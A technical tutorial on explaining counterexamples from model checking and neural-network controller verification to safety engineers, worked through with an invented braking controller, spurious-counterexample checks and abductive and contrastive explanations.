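# Explaining Counterexamples from Neural-Network Controller Verification to Safety Engineers

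## What a verifier reports and what a safety engineer needs from it

Formal verification uses software to prove that a system meets a stated requirement in every situation that a mathematical model of the system allows. When the requirement does not hold, many tools return a counterexample, a concrete input or run of the system that violates it. Counterexample explanation turns that result into something an engineer can understand and act on. The engineers who need it most are often safety engineers, whose job is to find out how a machine could hurt people and to prevent it. Many of them have no training in the logic behind the tools.

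Two kinds of tool produce counterexamples. A model checker searches all behaviours of a formal model for a violation of a requirement, and researchers have spent about two decades making its output readable. A network verifier checks a neural network, which is a function learned from data rather than written by a programmer. It either proves that no input in a given set makes the network violate a condition, or returns an input that does. Designers now use neural networks to control cars, aircraft and robots, so a violating input can cause a car not to brake. But the input is a point in a continuous space, and the network has no named states or lines of code that an engineer could trace the failure to.

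### Model checking and its traces

A model checker needs a model and a requirement. The model is a finite set of states, each a combination of values for the system's variables, with rules for which state can follow which. The requirement is a formula in a temporal logic, which has operators for time. In linear temporal logic, a common one, G p means that p holds at every future moment, F p that it holds at some future moment, and X p that it holds at the next. If some run of the model breaks the formula, the model checker returns that run as a trace, a sequence of states from the start to the violation. According to the survey *Counterexamples in Model Checking*, the trace's main purpose is to help the designer find the source of the error.

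A small case comes from Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues, in *NuSMV 2.7 Tutorial*, the introduction to a model checker called NuSMV. Two processes share a resource. Each is idle, entering, critical (using the resource) or exiting, and a shared flag, the semaphore, should keep them from using the resource together. One requirement is that both are never critical at once, and NuSMV proves it. Another is that a process which starts to enter always gets in eventually:

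G (proc1.state = entering -> F proc1.state = critical)

This one fails. NuSMV prints a trace of seven states, the last identical to the second, so that the run can go round for ever. A shortened piece from the middle looks like this:

```
-> State: 1.3 <-
     proc2.state = entering
     [...]
-> State: 1.4 <-
     [...]
     proc2.state = critical
-> Input: 1.5 <-
     _process_selector_ = proc1
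     [...]
```

The trace takes some effort to read even at this size. NuSMV prints only the variables that changed in the last step, so the reader has to carry the other values forward, and state 1.5 has nothing printed under it. That blank state is the most important one, because there the scheduler (the "process selector") gives process 1 its turn while process 2 occupies the resource, so process 1 cannot move. Process 2 then leaves, goes idle, and comes back, and process 1 again gets its turn at the wrong moment. A designer could add a queue to the semaphore, assume a fairer scheduler, or drop the requirement, but the trace gives no reason to prefer one of these.

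Edmund Clarke, one of the inventors of model checking, remarked that some people use the method just for its counterexamples. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Counterexample Explanation*, quote the remark and then give five reasons why engineers struggle with them:

- A raw trace is often long and cryptic.
- Many of its states have nothing to do with the error.
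- Many of the variables within a state have nothing to do with the violated requirement.
- Engineers do the debugging by hand, which takes time and invites mistakes.
- The trace exhibits a symptom and does not mark the place in the model where the fault sits.

Software can do much to shorten a counterexample and remove its irrelevant parts. Locating the fault seems harder because, as with the semaphore, it may be in the model, in an assumption about the environment, or in the requirement itself.

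Practising engineers report similar trouble. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch for *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*. One safety engineer, a self-rated expert in formal methods, wrote that people often believe they understand a temporal-logic formula while using it wrongly. A research engineer called the inconsistencies that verification tools detect "cryptic" and wanted more support in getting a useful explanation from them. The difficulty therefore extends beyond beginners, and engineers' belief that they have understood a result or formula is weak evidence that they have.

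### Neural controllers and the verifier's query

A neural network is a function built from simple arithmetic. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) presents it as a graph whose nodes each take in numbers and output a number. Some nodes multiply their inputs by constants and add another constant. Others apply an activation function, very often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With enough activation functions the graph can approximate any continuous function, whereas without any it would reduce to a single linear formula. Training sets the constants, and an individual constant generally has no meaning that an engineer could name.

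A controller reads the state of a physical system and chooses an action, over and over. A small invented controller, the braking example, is simple enough to work through by hand. It reads three inputs:

- the closing speed v, from 0 to 20 m/s, at which the car approaches an obstacle
- the gap d to the obstacle, from 0 to 60 m
- the lane offset o, from −1 to 1 m, which is the car's sideways distance from the middle of the lane

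From these it computes a score,

s = 2v − d − 6·ReLU(v − 15),

and it brakes when s is at least 0. The requirement is that it must brake whenever d is at most 2v, in other words whenever the obstacle is two seconds away or less at the current closing speed. Now take v = 18, d = 24 and o = 0.3. The obstacle is 1.3 seconds away, so the car must brake. The score is 36 − 24 − 18 = −6, and the car does not brake.

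To find such a point automatically, an engineer asks the network verifier whether any input satisfies a condition P and produces an output that satisfies a condition Q. P describes the inputs of interest, and Q describes the *forbidden* outputs. An input that meets both conditions is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest in which every specification defines a counterexample this way.

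In the braking example, P consists of the three input ranges plus the condition d ≤ 2v, and Q is s < 0. The contest uses a standard query language, VNN-LIB. In its original version, as Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, explain, names beginning with X stand for the network's inputs and names beginning with Y for its outputs. Written in that manner, the braking query is:

```
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X0) (<= X0 20.0)))    ; closing speed
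(assert (and (<= 0.0 X1) (<= X1 60.0)))    ; gap
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X2) (<= X2 1.0)))    ; lane offset
(assert (<= X1 (* 2.0 X0)))                ; braking required
(assert (> 0.0 Y0))                        ; no braking
```

The verifier returns a list of values: X0 = 18, X1 = 24, X2 = 0.3, Y0 = −6. The comments after the semicolons are for the reader, and the verifier ignores them. Real queries are much harder to read. The tool Vehicle generates queries from a more readable language, and its manual page *Verifying a specification* describes these queries as very low-level, often extremely large and very difficult to read.

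Testing cannot prove that the answer to such a query is "no", because there are infinitely many inputs, so verifiers reason about whole sets of inputs. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) summarises branch and bound, the method behind the leading tools. The verifier first computes linear upper and lower bounds on the output that hold for every input in the set. If the bounds exclude Q, the proof is finished. If they are too loose, the verifier splits the problem, either by dividing the input set or by treating separately the cases where a particular ReLU is on and off. It then bounds each part and keeps splitting until it has proved every part or found a counterexample.

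One cut is enough for the braking example. At closing speeds up to 15 m/s, the ReLU outputs zero and the score is 2v − d, which cannot be negative when d ≤ 2v, so this half contains no violation. Above 15 m/s, the score is 90 − 4v − d, and the verifier finds a violation at (18, 24, 0.3). Larger networks may need more cuts than the verifier has time to make. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces control engineers to the verifier α,β-CROWN. Because it can run out of time, it may answer "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", and the last gives the engineer neither a counterexample nor a proof.

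### One decision or a whole run

The braking query concerns one decision at one instant. Checking a network like this, by itself, is open-loop verification. Closed-loop verification checks the network together with the physical system over time, and it has its own category in an annual competition on verifying continuous and hybrid systems, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes. In the formulation of Akinwande and colleagues, a system in state x moves in one time step δ to the state

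x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ,

where F describes how the system moves of its own accord, u(x) is the network's output, the matrix B translates that output into an effect on the state, and ε is a disturbance. The system is safe if every run from a permitted starting state reaches a goal set within a fixed number of steps and no run enters an unsafe set on the way. A closed-loop counterexample is therefore a trace, as in model checking, except that its states consist of real numbers.

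A controller can fail one kind of check and pass the other. Suppose the car in the braking example keeps closing at 18 m/s. After a third of a second the gap has shrunk from 24 m to 18 m, the score reaches zero, and the controller brakes. Under the requirement, it should have braked at 36 m. Losing 18 m/s of closing speed within 36 m takes a deceleration of 4.5 m/s², but doing so within 18 m takes 9 m/s², which is about the most an ordinary car manages on dry asphalt. Whether the late decision ends in a collision depends on the brakes and the road, which the open-loop query doesn't include. Its counterexample shows that the controller made a wrong decision, but the engineer still has to find out whether that decision leads to an accident.

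Engineers cannot always verify the closed loop because, according to Akinwande and colleagues, closed-loop tools do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion of real autonomous systems. Open-loop tools do run on large networks, and checking single decisions can still give a guarantee over time. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) gives the example of a car that has to stay at a positive position p and whose controller sets a velocity w at least every T seconds. If every decision satisfies p + Tw > 0, the car is still at a positive position when the next decision comes, and the same argument applies again, so the position stays positive indefinitely. The network verifier only has to search for a single decision that breaks the inequality. Such a counterexample identifies a state in which the safety argument no longer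 holds, but a crash may or may not follow.

"Verified controller" means that a tool has proved a particular property of the controller, not that the controller never fails. No counterexample to the proved property exists, so there is nothing to explain about it. The failures that need explaining arise either because the proof failed and the verifier returned a violation, or because the controller met a situation outside the proof's assumptions. A proof about closing speeds of up to 20 m/s does not cover 25 m/s, or a sensor that misreports the gap. Assumptions can also fail in practice. Prebet and colleagues found that the simulator supplied with their highway controller did not behave as its written specification described, and their guarantees held only for the specification.

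### What the engineer has to do with the result

In a hazard analysis, safety engineers list the situations in which a machine could injure someone and judge how severe and how likely each one is. Failure mode and effects analysis examines how each component can fail, what would follow, and whether anyone would notice in time. A fault tree starts with one hazard, such as "car hits obstacle", and works back through "and" and "or" branches to the combinations of events that could cause it. Safety standards such as IEC 61508, and ISO 26262 for road vehicles, call for such methods. Kaleeswaran and colleagues observe in their review that engineers still often carry them out by hand.

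The point (18, 24, 0.3) does not fit into any of these documents as it stands. In the fault tree, it belongs somewhere under "controller does not brake in time", but each entry in a fault tree is an event that can happen many times and that an engineer can assign a likelihood. A single point in a continuous space has a likelihood of practically zero. The engineer needs to know what kind of situation the point belongs to, and the verifier does not report this.

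An explanation is intelligible here if it lets an engineer say what failed, why it failed, when it will happen again, and what to change. The verifier's output in the braking example gives an engineer little of this information.

The easiest of the four tests is whether the engineer can tell **what failed**, and the verifier's raw output nearly passes it. Once someone has translated X0, X1 and X2 back into speed, gap and offset, the engineer can say that the car did not brake with an obstacle 1.3 seconds away.

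The verifier's reply lists three inputs, and the lane offset of 0.3 m looks as important as the speed. An engineer could reasonably suspect that the car ignored the obstacle because it was off-centre.

A safety engineer can't tell from one counterexample at 18 m/s when else the failure would occur. It might occur only at 18 m/s, at every speed above some threshold, or in scattered ranges of speed. These possibilities carry very different risks on the road.

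The engineer needs to know what to change. They could retrain the network on more high-speed cases, add a conventional rule that overrides it, limit the speeds at which the car may use it, or relax the two-second requirement if they decide it was too strict. In the procedure that Kaleeswaran and colleagues describe at Bosch, the engineer corrects the model or the requirements and then reruns the verification, so a wrong guess means at least one more round.

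In all four tests, an observer can compare what the engineer says with the facts, rather than rely on how clear the explanation felt. The Bosch engineer's remark about formulas that people only think they understand is a good reason to test this way.

Anyone who has the formula for the score can pass the tests without help, because it shows that the last term subtracts too much at high speed and that o is missing. Reading the formula works here because the network contains a single ReLU. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the competition of Ladner and colleagues have about 13,000 parameters each, and they are small by current standards. The braking example is useful because its right answer is clear, so one can check whether a method reaches it without using the formula.

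### Named signals, measured quantities and pixels

How much of the work remains depends heavily on the inputs. The easiest case is a trace of Boolean signals. In their study at Bosch, Kaleeswaran and colleagues used an airbag system with four collision sensors. One component turns the sensor signals into a signal named collision_detected, and another turns that into the signal that fires the airbag. If the left sensor is true in a trace but collision_detected stays false, an engineer who knows the system can tell at once which component to inspect. The names come from the design, the intermediate signal narrows down the location, and each value has only one alternative. The main difficulty with such traces is the one described above, that they contain too many states and variables.

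A neural controller with about five to fifteen named inputs keeps part of this advantage. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, the competition's benchmark of safety certificates for control systems has between two and six, and the highway controller of Prebet and colleagues takes the states of up to five cars as input. Engineers can still state requirements in their own terms, such as Albarghouthi's example that an aircraft should turn right when an intruder approaches from the left. They can also read a counterexample as a physical situation, since they know what a value like 18 m/s means.

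However, the values are continuous, so an input no longer has a single "other value", and a counterexample usually has infinitely many close neighbours that also fail. The network also has no signal like collision_detected between input and output. It computes intermediate numbers, but no designer chose them or gave them a meaning, so the engineer cannot trace the failure inward from signal to signal.

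When a controller reads camera pixels, its inputs don't have meaningful names either. The largest image network among the competition's benchmarks, which is a classifier and not a controller, takes 150,528 input values, so a counterexample for it is a list of 150,528 numbers. Displaying the list as a picture helps, but an engineer can't enter the brightness of one pixel as a cause in a fault tree.

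The requirement is harder to write down when the inputs are pixels. For the braking example, "the obstacle is at most two seconds away" is a simple inequality between two inputs. Nobody knows how to express the same condition as inequalities over pixels, and Albarghouthi notes more generally that people use deep learning for such tasks because they cannot define them mathematically. Queries about image networks therefore tend to be weaker. The verifier takes a given picture, allows each pixel to change slightly, and searches for a version on which the output changes. When it finds one, even the first test is difficult, because the engineer knows that a small change in brightness altered the network's output but does not yet know whether a camera on a real road could ever record that picture.

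## Confirming that the counterexample describes a real failure

A verifier works on a mathematical model of the controller, the car and the requirement. If the model differs from the real system, the verifier can find a failure that the real system does not have, which is called a spurious counterexample. Anyone who acts on an explanation of a spurious counterexample may retrain or restrict a controller that was working. Engineers therefore have to confirm that the failure is real before they explain it.

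### Replay and refinement in model checking

Model checkers have long reported some counterexamples that are not real failures. The full model of a system often has too many states to search, so the tool searches a smaller, abstract model in which each state stands for many original ones. The abstract model allows everything the original can do and usually more. A proof about the abstract model therefore holds for the original, but a counterexample may depend on behaviour that the original doesn't have.

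Suppose an abstract model of a car approaching an obstacle records only whether the gap is "far" (more than 40 m), "near" (up to 40 m) or "zero", and the car closes at most 10 m per step. "Near" can follow "far", because a car at 45 m can move to 35 m. "Zero" can follow "near", because a car at 5 m can hit the obstacle. The abstract model therefore contains the run "far", "near", "zero". No real car can follow this run, because a car that starts more than 40 m away is still more than 20 m away after two steps.

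The usual remedy is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Chadha and Viswanathan, 2008) describes a loop in which the tool starts with a coarse abstraction, checks whether the original system can reproduce the counterexample, and refines the abstraction if it cannot. The loop ends with a proof or a valid counterexample. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the refinement step for systems with physical parts. The tool finds the abstract state where the replay breaks off and splits it into the part that the preceding step can reach and the rest. In the example, "near" becomes "30 to 40 m" and "under 30 m", and the two-step crash disappears. If a longer abstract run still ends in a crash, the tool repeats the procedure. *Counterexample-Guided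 Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems (Full Version)* (2025) proves, for its own class of systems, that the refined model no longer admits the same spurious trace and that a non-spurious trace shows that the system is incorrect.

A little explanation can sometimes help confirm whether a counterexample describes a real failure. The hardware verification method in *NeuroAbs* (2026) reduces a counterexample to the inputs that matter for the violation. In one example, only one input remained, and it represented a value that the abstraction had left open. The violation therefore came from the abstraction, and the remedy was to restore the original statement.

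Replay works almost unchanged for neural controllers. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a search tool for neural networks proposes a starting state and inputs, and a simulator runs them in the actual system model. If the run doesn't reach the unsafe set, the method marks the counterexample as spurious, excludes it and searches again. Excluding single points achieves little in a continuous space because the next candidate can be right beside the last one. Refinement also applies to neural controllers, but mostly inside the verifier, where it means splitting the problem into cases. This helps the engineer less than refinement in model checking, because a case distinction on one of the network's ReLUs usually isn't readable the way a new abstract state such as "30 to 40 m" is.

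### Bounds that are too loose

In the braking example, ReLU(v − 15) never exceeds v/4 for closing speeds from 0 to 20 m/s. A verifier can replace the ReLU with the line v/4 and conclude that the score is at least v/2 − d. At v = 10 and d = 18, this bound is −13, which looks like a failure to brake, but the real score is 2 and the car brakes.

The alarming value at a spurious point comes from a bound, not from the network, so running the point through the network exposes it in a fraction of a second. Splitting the speeds at 15 m/s, as before, also removes the error. Li and colleagues explain that the over-approximation error generally shrinks as the pieces get smaller. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses spurious points to guide the choice of the next split. Each is the corner of a box where the verifier's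 existing linear lower bound is smallest, with every input at its low end if its weight is positive and at its high end if its weight is negative.

A good open-loop verifier does all this before it reports anything. The problem is harder to resolve in closed-loop verification. The tool computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then uses that set as the start of the next step. The set can also include states the system can't reach, and the tool carries these forward. If the set eventually overlaps the unsafe region, a real run may or may not enter that region. Confirming the failure requires finding a starting state whose run does.

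### Inputs that no run reaches

An open-loop query covers every combination of inputs in the stated ranges, including combinations that never occur. If a separate limiter kept the closing speed below 15 m/s at gaps under 40 m, the point (18, 24, 0.3) would still violate the query, but no car would ever reach it. The network does make the wrong decision at that point, so its output doesn't show whether a car could get there, and the engineer has to look at the rest of the system to find out.

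A run that reaches the state is the most direct evidence. In the braking example without a limiter, a car that starts 60 m away at 18 m/s does not brake until the gap is 18 m, so after two seconds it is 24 m away and still travelling at 18 m/s. For less obvious systems, a tool can search for such a run. *NExG* (Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala, 2022) trains a network to estimate how the starting state must change for the run to end closer to a chosen target. The method moves the start in small steps and regularly runs a new simulation, because the estimation errors add up.

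If the search finds nothing, the state may still be reachable. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer trained a controller to steer an airship around obstacles in random wind. It did not crash in 30,000 time steps of evaluation, but verification then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions are dangerous only under particular sequences of gusts, which random simulation almost never produces.

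### Deriving the query from a proved control envelope

Unreachable states can also be excluded by proof, and this is where the main method of Teuber and colleagues comes in. They begin with a controller much simpler than the network and describe it in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that mix computation with differential equations. The formula [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every run of the program α. The simple controller is a control envelope, which does not fix one action but lists all permitted actions for each state. With a theorem prover, an engineer proves

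φ → [(α_ctrl ; α_plant)*] ψ.

If the system starts in a state satisfying φ, then ψ still holds however many times the envelope's choice of action and the physical motion alternate.

Their running example is a cruise control. The gap to the car ahead is p, the relative velocity v is negative when the gap is closing, B is the strongest braking, and the controller decides at least every T seconds. The envelope always permits full braking. It permits zero acceleration only if

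2B(p + Tv) > v²,

so that the gap left after T seconds of coasting is still longer than the stopping distance v²/(2B). A similar but longer condition governs other accelerations. The proof rests on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every round preserves. Here it is p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v², which means that full braking would still prevent a collision.

An existing technique called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a monitor, a formula that is true whenever the envelope permits the chosen action in the current state. If ζ_s is the invariant and ζ_c the monitor, the query for the network is

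ζ_s ∧ ¬ζ_c.

The verifier searches the invariant for a state where the network chooses a forbidden action. If no such state exists, the envelope's safety proof also applies to the network, however long the system runs.

The paper sets B = 100 and T = 0.1. At a gap of 5 and a velocity of −25, the stopping distance is 3.125, so full braking would still prevent a collision, and the state satisfies the invariant. If the network chooses zero acceleration, the gap after 0.1 seconds is 2.5, and a collision is unavoidable. An engineer can understand this counterexample fairly easily because the car could still have stopped in time when the network chose not to brake.

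As the paper defines it, the invariant over-approximates the states that the system can reach, so it includes some unreachable ones. This cannot invalidate a proof, but a counterexample inside the invariant may be unreachable. Teuber and colleagues therefore took starting states from the violating parts of the input space and simulated runs from them. One run ended in a crash after a wrong decision close to the state above.

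### Curved requirements and straight approximations

Conditions such as 2Bp ≥ v² are nonlinear, and most network verifiers accept only linear ones. Teuber and colleagues enclose each curve between piecewise linear approximations and divide the input space into pieces that an existing verifier can handle. For one aircraft network, this took about 19,000 queries, where naive rewriting could have produced 39 trillion. The approximation introduces new spurious counterexamples.

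The braking example can show how. Suppose the engineers replace the two-second rule with a stopping distance, so that the car must brake whenever d ≤ v²/9, the distance it needs at a deceleration of 4.5 m/s². Between 0 and 20 m/s the straight line 20v/9 lies above this curve, so the linear query demands braking whenever d ≤ 20v/9. The verifier could then return either of two points:

- At v = 10 and d = 21, the score is −1 and the car does not brake. The linear condition demands braking, but the real stopping distance is only 11.1 m.
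- At v = 15.5 and d = 30, the score is −2 and the car does not brake. The real stopping distance is 26.7 m, so again it did not have to.

Substituting each point into the original requirement shows that both are spurious. Discarding both would still be a mistake, because there are real violations near the point at 15.5 m/s, including (18, 24, 0.3).

Teuber and colleagues avoid this mistake by testing a whole region. They record which ReLUs are on and which are off at the reported point. All inputs with the same record form a polytope ι, and on it the network is a single linear function ω. They then ask an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas has a solution, whether some input z and output x⁺ satisfy

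z ∈ ι, x⁺ = ω(z), q_l(z, x⁺) and q_n(z, x⁺),

where q_l contains the linear conditions and q_n the original nonlinear ones. If no solution exists, the entire region is spurious.

At v = 10 the region is v ≤ 15, where the score is 2v − d. A violation there needs d > 2v and d ≤ v²/9, which is possible only above 18 m/s, so the region contains none. At v = 15.5 the region is v ≥ 15, where the score is 90 − 4v − d. Violations exist there from about 15.7 m/s upwards, so the solver can return one, and the engineer should explain that point instead of the one the verifier first reported. The solver's task stays small because the number of unknowns depends on the network's inputs, not on the network's size.

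In practice the filter removes many counterexamples. For a cruise-control network with four layers of 64 ReLUs, it rejected between 1,306 and 5,658 regions, depending on the approximation. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network used after the advice "do not climb", it rejected every counterexample the linear approximation produced, and the network proved to be safe for intruders in level flight. Explaining the unfiltered results would have meant describing failures the network does not have. Six of the eight networks in that study did have real violations, in thousands of regions each, and grouping these is a separate task.

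### Rounding, time steps and timing

Computers add numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that a deployed network is therefore a different mathematical object from the one verifiers analyse, and that its behaviour can depend on the environment it runs in. More exact arithmetic in the verifier does not help unless the deployed network uses it too. The paper focuses mainly on hidden behaviour that verification misses, but the same difference can produce a violation that exists only in the verifier. An output very close to the threshold is a reason to suspect this. Rounding could change the sign of a braking score of −0.0000001, but not one of −6. The engineer should run the input on the deployed software and hardware, more than once if the results vary.

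A simulator computes approximate states at fixed time steps, so simulated traces contain errors, and some crashes disappear when the steps are finer. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* how two closed-loop tools guard against this. When a random simulation violates the requirement, CORA repeats that run with reachability analysis, because simulations are not sound. JuliaReach computes a set that encloses its violating run.

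A counterexample also may not be real if the tool models the controller's timing incorrectly. In the competition's pendulum benchmark, the network chooses an action every 0.05 seconds and holds it until the next choice. The tool immrax instead models the network as reacting continuously. It found a violation, whereas the three other tools proved that the requirement holds. The violating run comes from a system that differs from the benchmark, which an engineer might not have noticed without the other tools' results.

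### What closed-loop tools return without a proof

The 2026 competition gives a fair picture of what an engineer can expect. Four tools tackled 12 benchmarks, some with several variants. Counting the entries that Sasaki and colleagues list for each tool gives:

| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
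| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

One of the two falsified entries for immrax is doubtful because the accompanying text describes the same case as verified. The table also makes the tools look somewhat better than they are, since the lists omit some cases that a tool could not handle. In the 2025 edition, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues state that for a fifth tool, NNV, the results for all benchmarks missing from its list were unknown because the method was too conservative.

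A "falsified" result usually includes a counterexample to explain. For the double pendulum with its "more robust" controller, CROWN-Reach gives the starting state (1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3) and a run that leaves the safe set. When the result is "unknown", the tool provides only a computed set that grew too large to prove anything.

An "unknown" verdict can result from a tool's limited precision, so it does not mean that a failure is probable. CORA returned "unknown" for the double pendulum's other controller, but CROWN-Reach proved that controller safe in about a minute by dividing the starting states into 225 parts, and JuliaReach proved it safe in 14 minutes. For a quadrotor, JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for a starting range a hundred times narrower in each of six dimensions, while CROWN-Reach proved it for the full range in just under an hour. The spacecraft-docking benchmark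 is still open, partly because its speed limit is nonlinear. Simulations look stable, but nobody has proved the requirement or found a run that violates it.

When the verifier returns "unknown", an engineer can still divide the starting states into parts, see which parts remain unproved, and search those for a violation. But the unproved parts don't yet give a cause to put into a hazard analysis.

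### An order of checks

The cheapest checks should come first, since any of them may make the later ones unnecessary.

1. **Ask for a concrete input or run.** If the verdict is "unknown", split the problem, allow more time or try another tool. There is nothing to explain yet.
2. **Run the input on the deployed network.** The output should be forbidden by a clear margin. In the braking example, the score at (18, 24, 0.3) is −6.
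3. **Substitute the input into the original requirement.** If the requirement turns out not to apply, test the whole region before dropping the case. The braking point passes, as 24 m is less than both the two-second distance and the stopping distance, which are 36 m at that speed.
4. **Look for a run that reaches the input.** Failing that, look for an invariant that excludes it. The car that starts 60 m away at 18 m/s settles this for the braking example. For a camera image, the equivalent is to ask whether a real camera could record it.
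5. **Continue the run with the real control period and a validated simulation.** This shows whether the wrong decision leads to the hazard. For the braking car, the answer stays open until the model includes the brakes and the road.

If the fourth check remains undecided, the engineer can still report the result, but as a wrong decision in a state that may never occur. If only the fifth check remains undecided, the wrong decision is real but has not yet been shown to lead to an accident.

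## Finding which inputs mattered

The braking counterexample is a real wrong decision, but it lists a speed, a gap and a lane offset without showing which of them mattered. An engineer who wants to know whether the lane offset mattered can simulate a few other offsets and will see the car fail to brake each time, but it might still brake at an offset that wasn't simulated. A verifier can rule this out because it reasons about all values of an input at once. The technique comes from model checking, where traces listed far too many variables.

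### Removing irrelevant variables from a trace

Model checkers often find traces with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of true-or-false variables that satisfy a formula. The solver usually gives every variable a value, including those with no bearing on the failure. *Minimal Assignments for Bounded Model Checking* (Ravi and Somenzi, 2004) illustrates this with a puzzle in which four children need 1, 2, 4 and 5 minutes to cross a bridge. The bridge holds two at a time, a pair walks at the slower child's pace, and every crossing needs their only flashlight. The requirement is that the puzzle has no solution, so the counterexample is a solution, here one that takes 12 minutes. Two input variables select who crosses next. The full trace lists both at every minute, even while children are on the bridge and the selection has no effect. The reduced trace shows them only when a crossing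 can start, and omits the second when its value makes no difference.

The reduction method, brute-force lifting, takes each starting value and input in turn and uses the solver to check whether the system could avoid the failure if that value were free and the other remaining values stayed fixed. If not, it drops the value. Across 15 examples, this removed an average of 71% of the starting values and inputs. The method can be slow because each value requires a solver call. For one circuit, the solver found the trace in 27 seconds, but the reduction took 39 minutes.

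Lifting removes so much because it preserves only the failure. Ravi and Somenzi also tried dropping values while keeping the whole formula true, which removed just 2 to 7% of the variables. The formula also describes how every gate computes its output, and keeping those descriptions true requires values that the failure doesn't depend on. Lifting can make a counterexample very short. In another of their examples, every three-step run from the starting state ends in the failure state, whatever the inputs are. The minimal counterexample then contains the starting state and no inputs, so a designer doesn't need to look for the cause among the inputs.

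A year later, in *A Faster Counterexample Minimization Algorithm Based on Refutation Analysis*, Shen, Qin and Li found a way to drop many values per solver call. When the solver proves that one value is irrelevant, its proof relies on only some of the others, so the method also drops every value the proof did not use. For a circuit with 1,352 free variables, lifting removed 1,109 of them in 619 seconds, and the faster method removed 1,017 in 0.14 seconds. Both papers measured how many variables were removed, but it would take user studies to find out whether engineers understand the shorter trace better.

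### Explanations and contrasts for one decision

The same question makes sense for a network's inputs. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, give the two definitions that this line of work uses. Let z be the input to explain, with values z₁ to zₙ, and let c = N(z) be the network's decision. A set E of inputs is an abductive explanation if holding the inputs in E at their values forces the decision, whatever the other inputs do:

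for every x: (xᵢ = zᵢ for all i in E) → N(x) = c

A set C of inputs is a contrastive example if changing the inputs in C, and no others, can alter the decision:

for some x: (xᵢ = zᵢ for all i outside C) and N(x) ≠ c

In a single query, the verifier fixes some inputs, leaves the rest free within their ranges, and searches for a different decision. If it proves that none exists, the fixed inputs are an abductive explanation. If it finds one, the free inputs are a contrastive example.

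The set of all inputs is always an explanation, and a useless one. The interesting explanations are minimal, which means that they stop being explanations if they lose any input. A greedy algorithm finds one with a single query per input:

```
E = all inputs
for each input i:
    fix the inputs in E except i, and free all others
    if the verifier proves that the decision cannot change:
        remove i from E
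```

This is nearly the same procedure as brute-force lifting, with a network verifier in place of the SAT solver. For the braking example at v = 18, d = 24 and o = 0.3, where the decision is "do not brake", it needs three queries:

| Fixed | Free | Can the car brake? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| v, d | o | No, the score is −6 at every offset | drop o |
| v | d, o | Yes, for example at d = 10, where the score is 8 | keep d |
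| d | v, o | Yes, for example at v = 16, where the score is 2 | keep v |

A proof rules out the lane offset as a factor for every value from −1 to 1 m, so nobody needs to investigate whether the car missed an off-centre obstacle. An engineer learns very little from the remaining inputs, {v, d}, because anyone would have guessed that a braking decision depends on the speed and the gap.

The contrast is more useful. The last row of the table shows that {v} is a contrastive example, and the verifier supplies a speed at which the car brakes. Any such speed satisfies the definition, but an engineer will want the one nearest to 18 m/s, which a few more queries over narrower speed ranges can find. It is 16.5 m/s, where the score is 33 − 24 − 9 = 0. At the same gap of 24 m, the controller brakes at 16.5 m/s but not at the *faster* 18 m/s, which is the opposite of what a designer would expect. An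 engineer can see that something goes wrong at high speed. Changing the gap gives a second contrast, the late braking at 18 m.

Contrastive examples and explanations also determine each other. Every explanation must contain at least one input from every contrastive example. Otherwise, one could change the decision without changing any of the explanation's inputs, so those inputs would not have forced the decision. A set that shares at least one element with each set in a collection is called a hitting set. The minimal explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive examples, and the minimal contrastive examples are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the explanations. In the braking example, the minimal contrastive examples are {v} and {d}, so the only minimal explanation is {v, d}.

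Bassan and colleagues show why this is useful with a toy network that has three inputs, each 0 or 1. At the input (1, 1, 1), inputs 1 and 2 together force the decision and neither does so alone, so {1, 2} is a minimal explanation. Input 3 forces the decision by itself, so {3} is a smaller one. The greedy algorithm returns {1, 2} if it tries to drop input 3 first, and {3} if it starts with input 1. The minimal contrastive examples are {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and the smallest set that hits both is {3}. Finding the smallest explanation from contrastive examples is often faster than searching for it directly, because networks tend to be sensitive to small changes, which makes small contrastive examples easy to find.

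### Runs with several decisions

A closed-loop counterexample is a run of multiple steps, and an input may matter at one step but not at another. Ten decisions by the braking controller involve 30 input values. Explaining each decision separately would list speed and gap ten times, even though their starting values largely determine the later ones.

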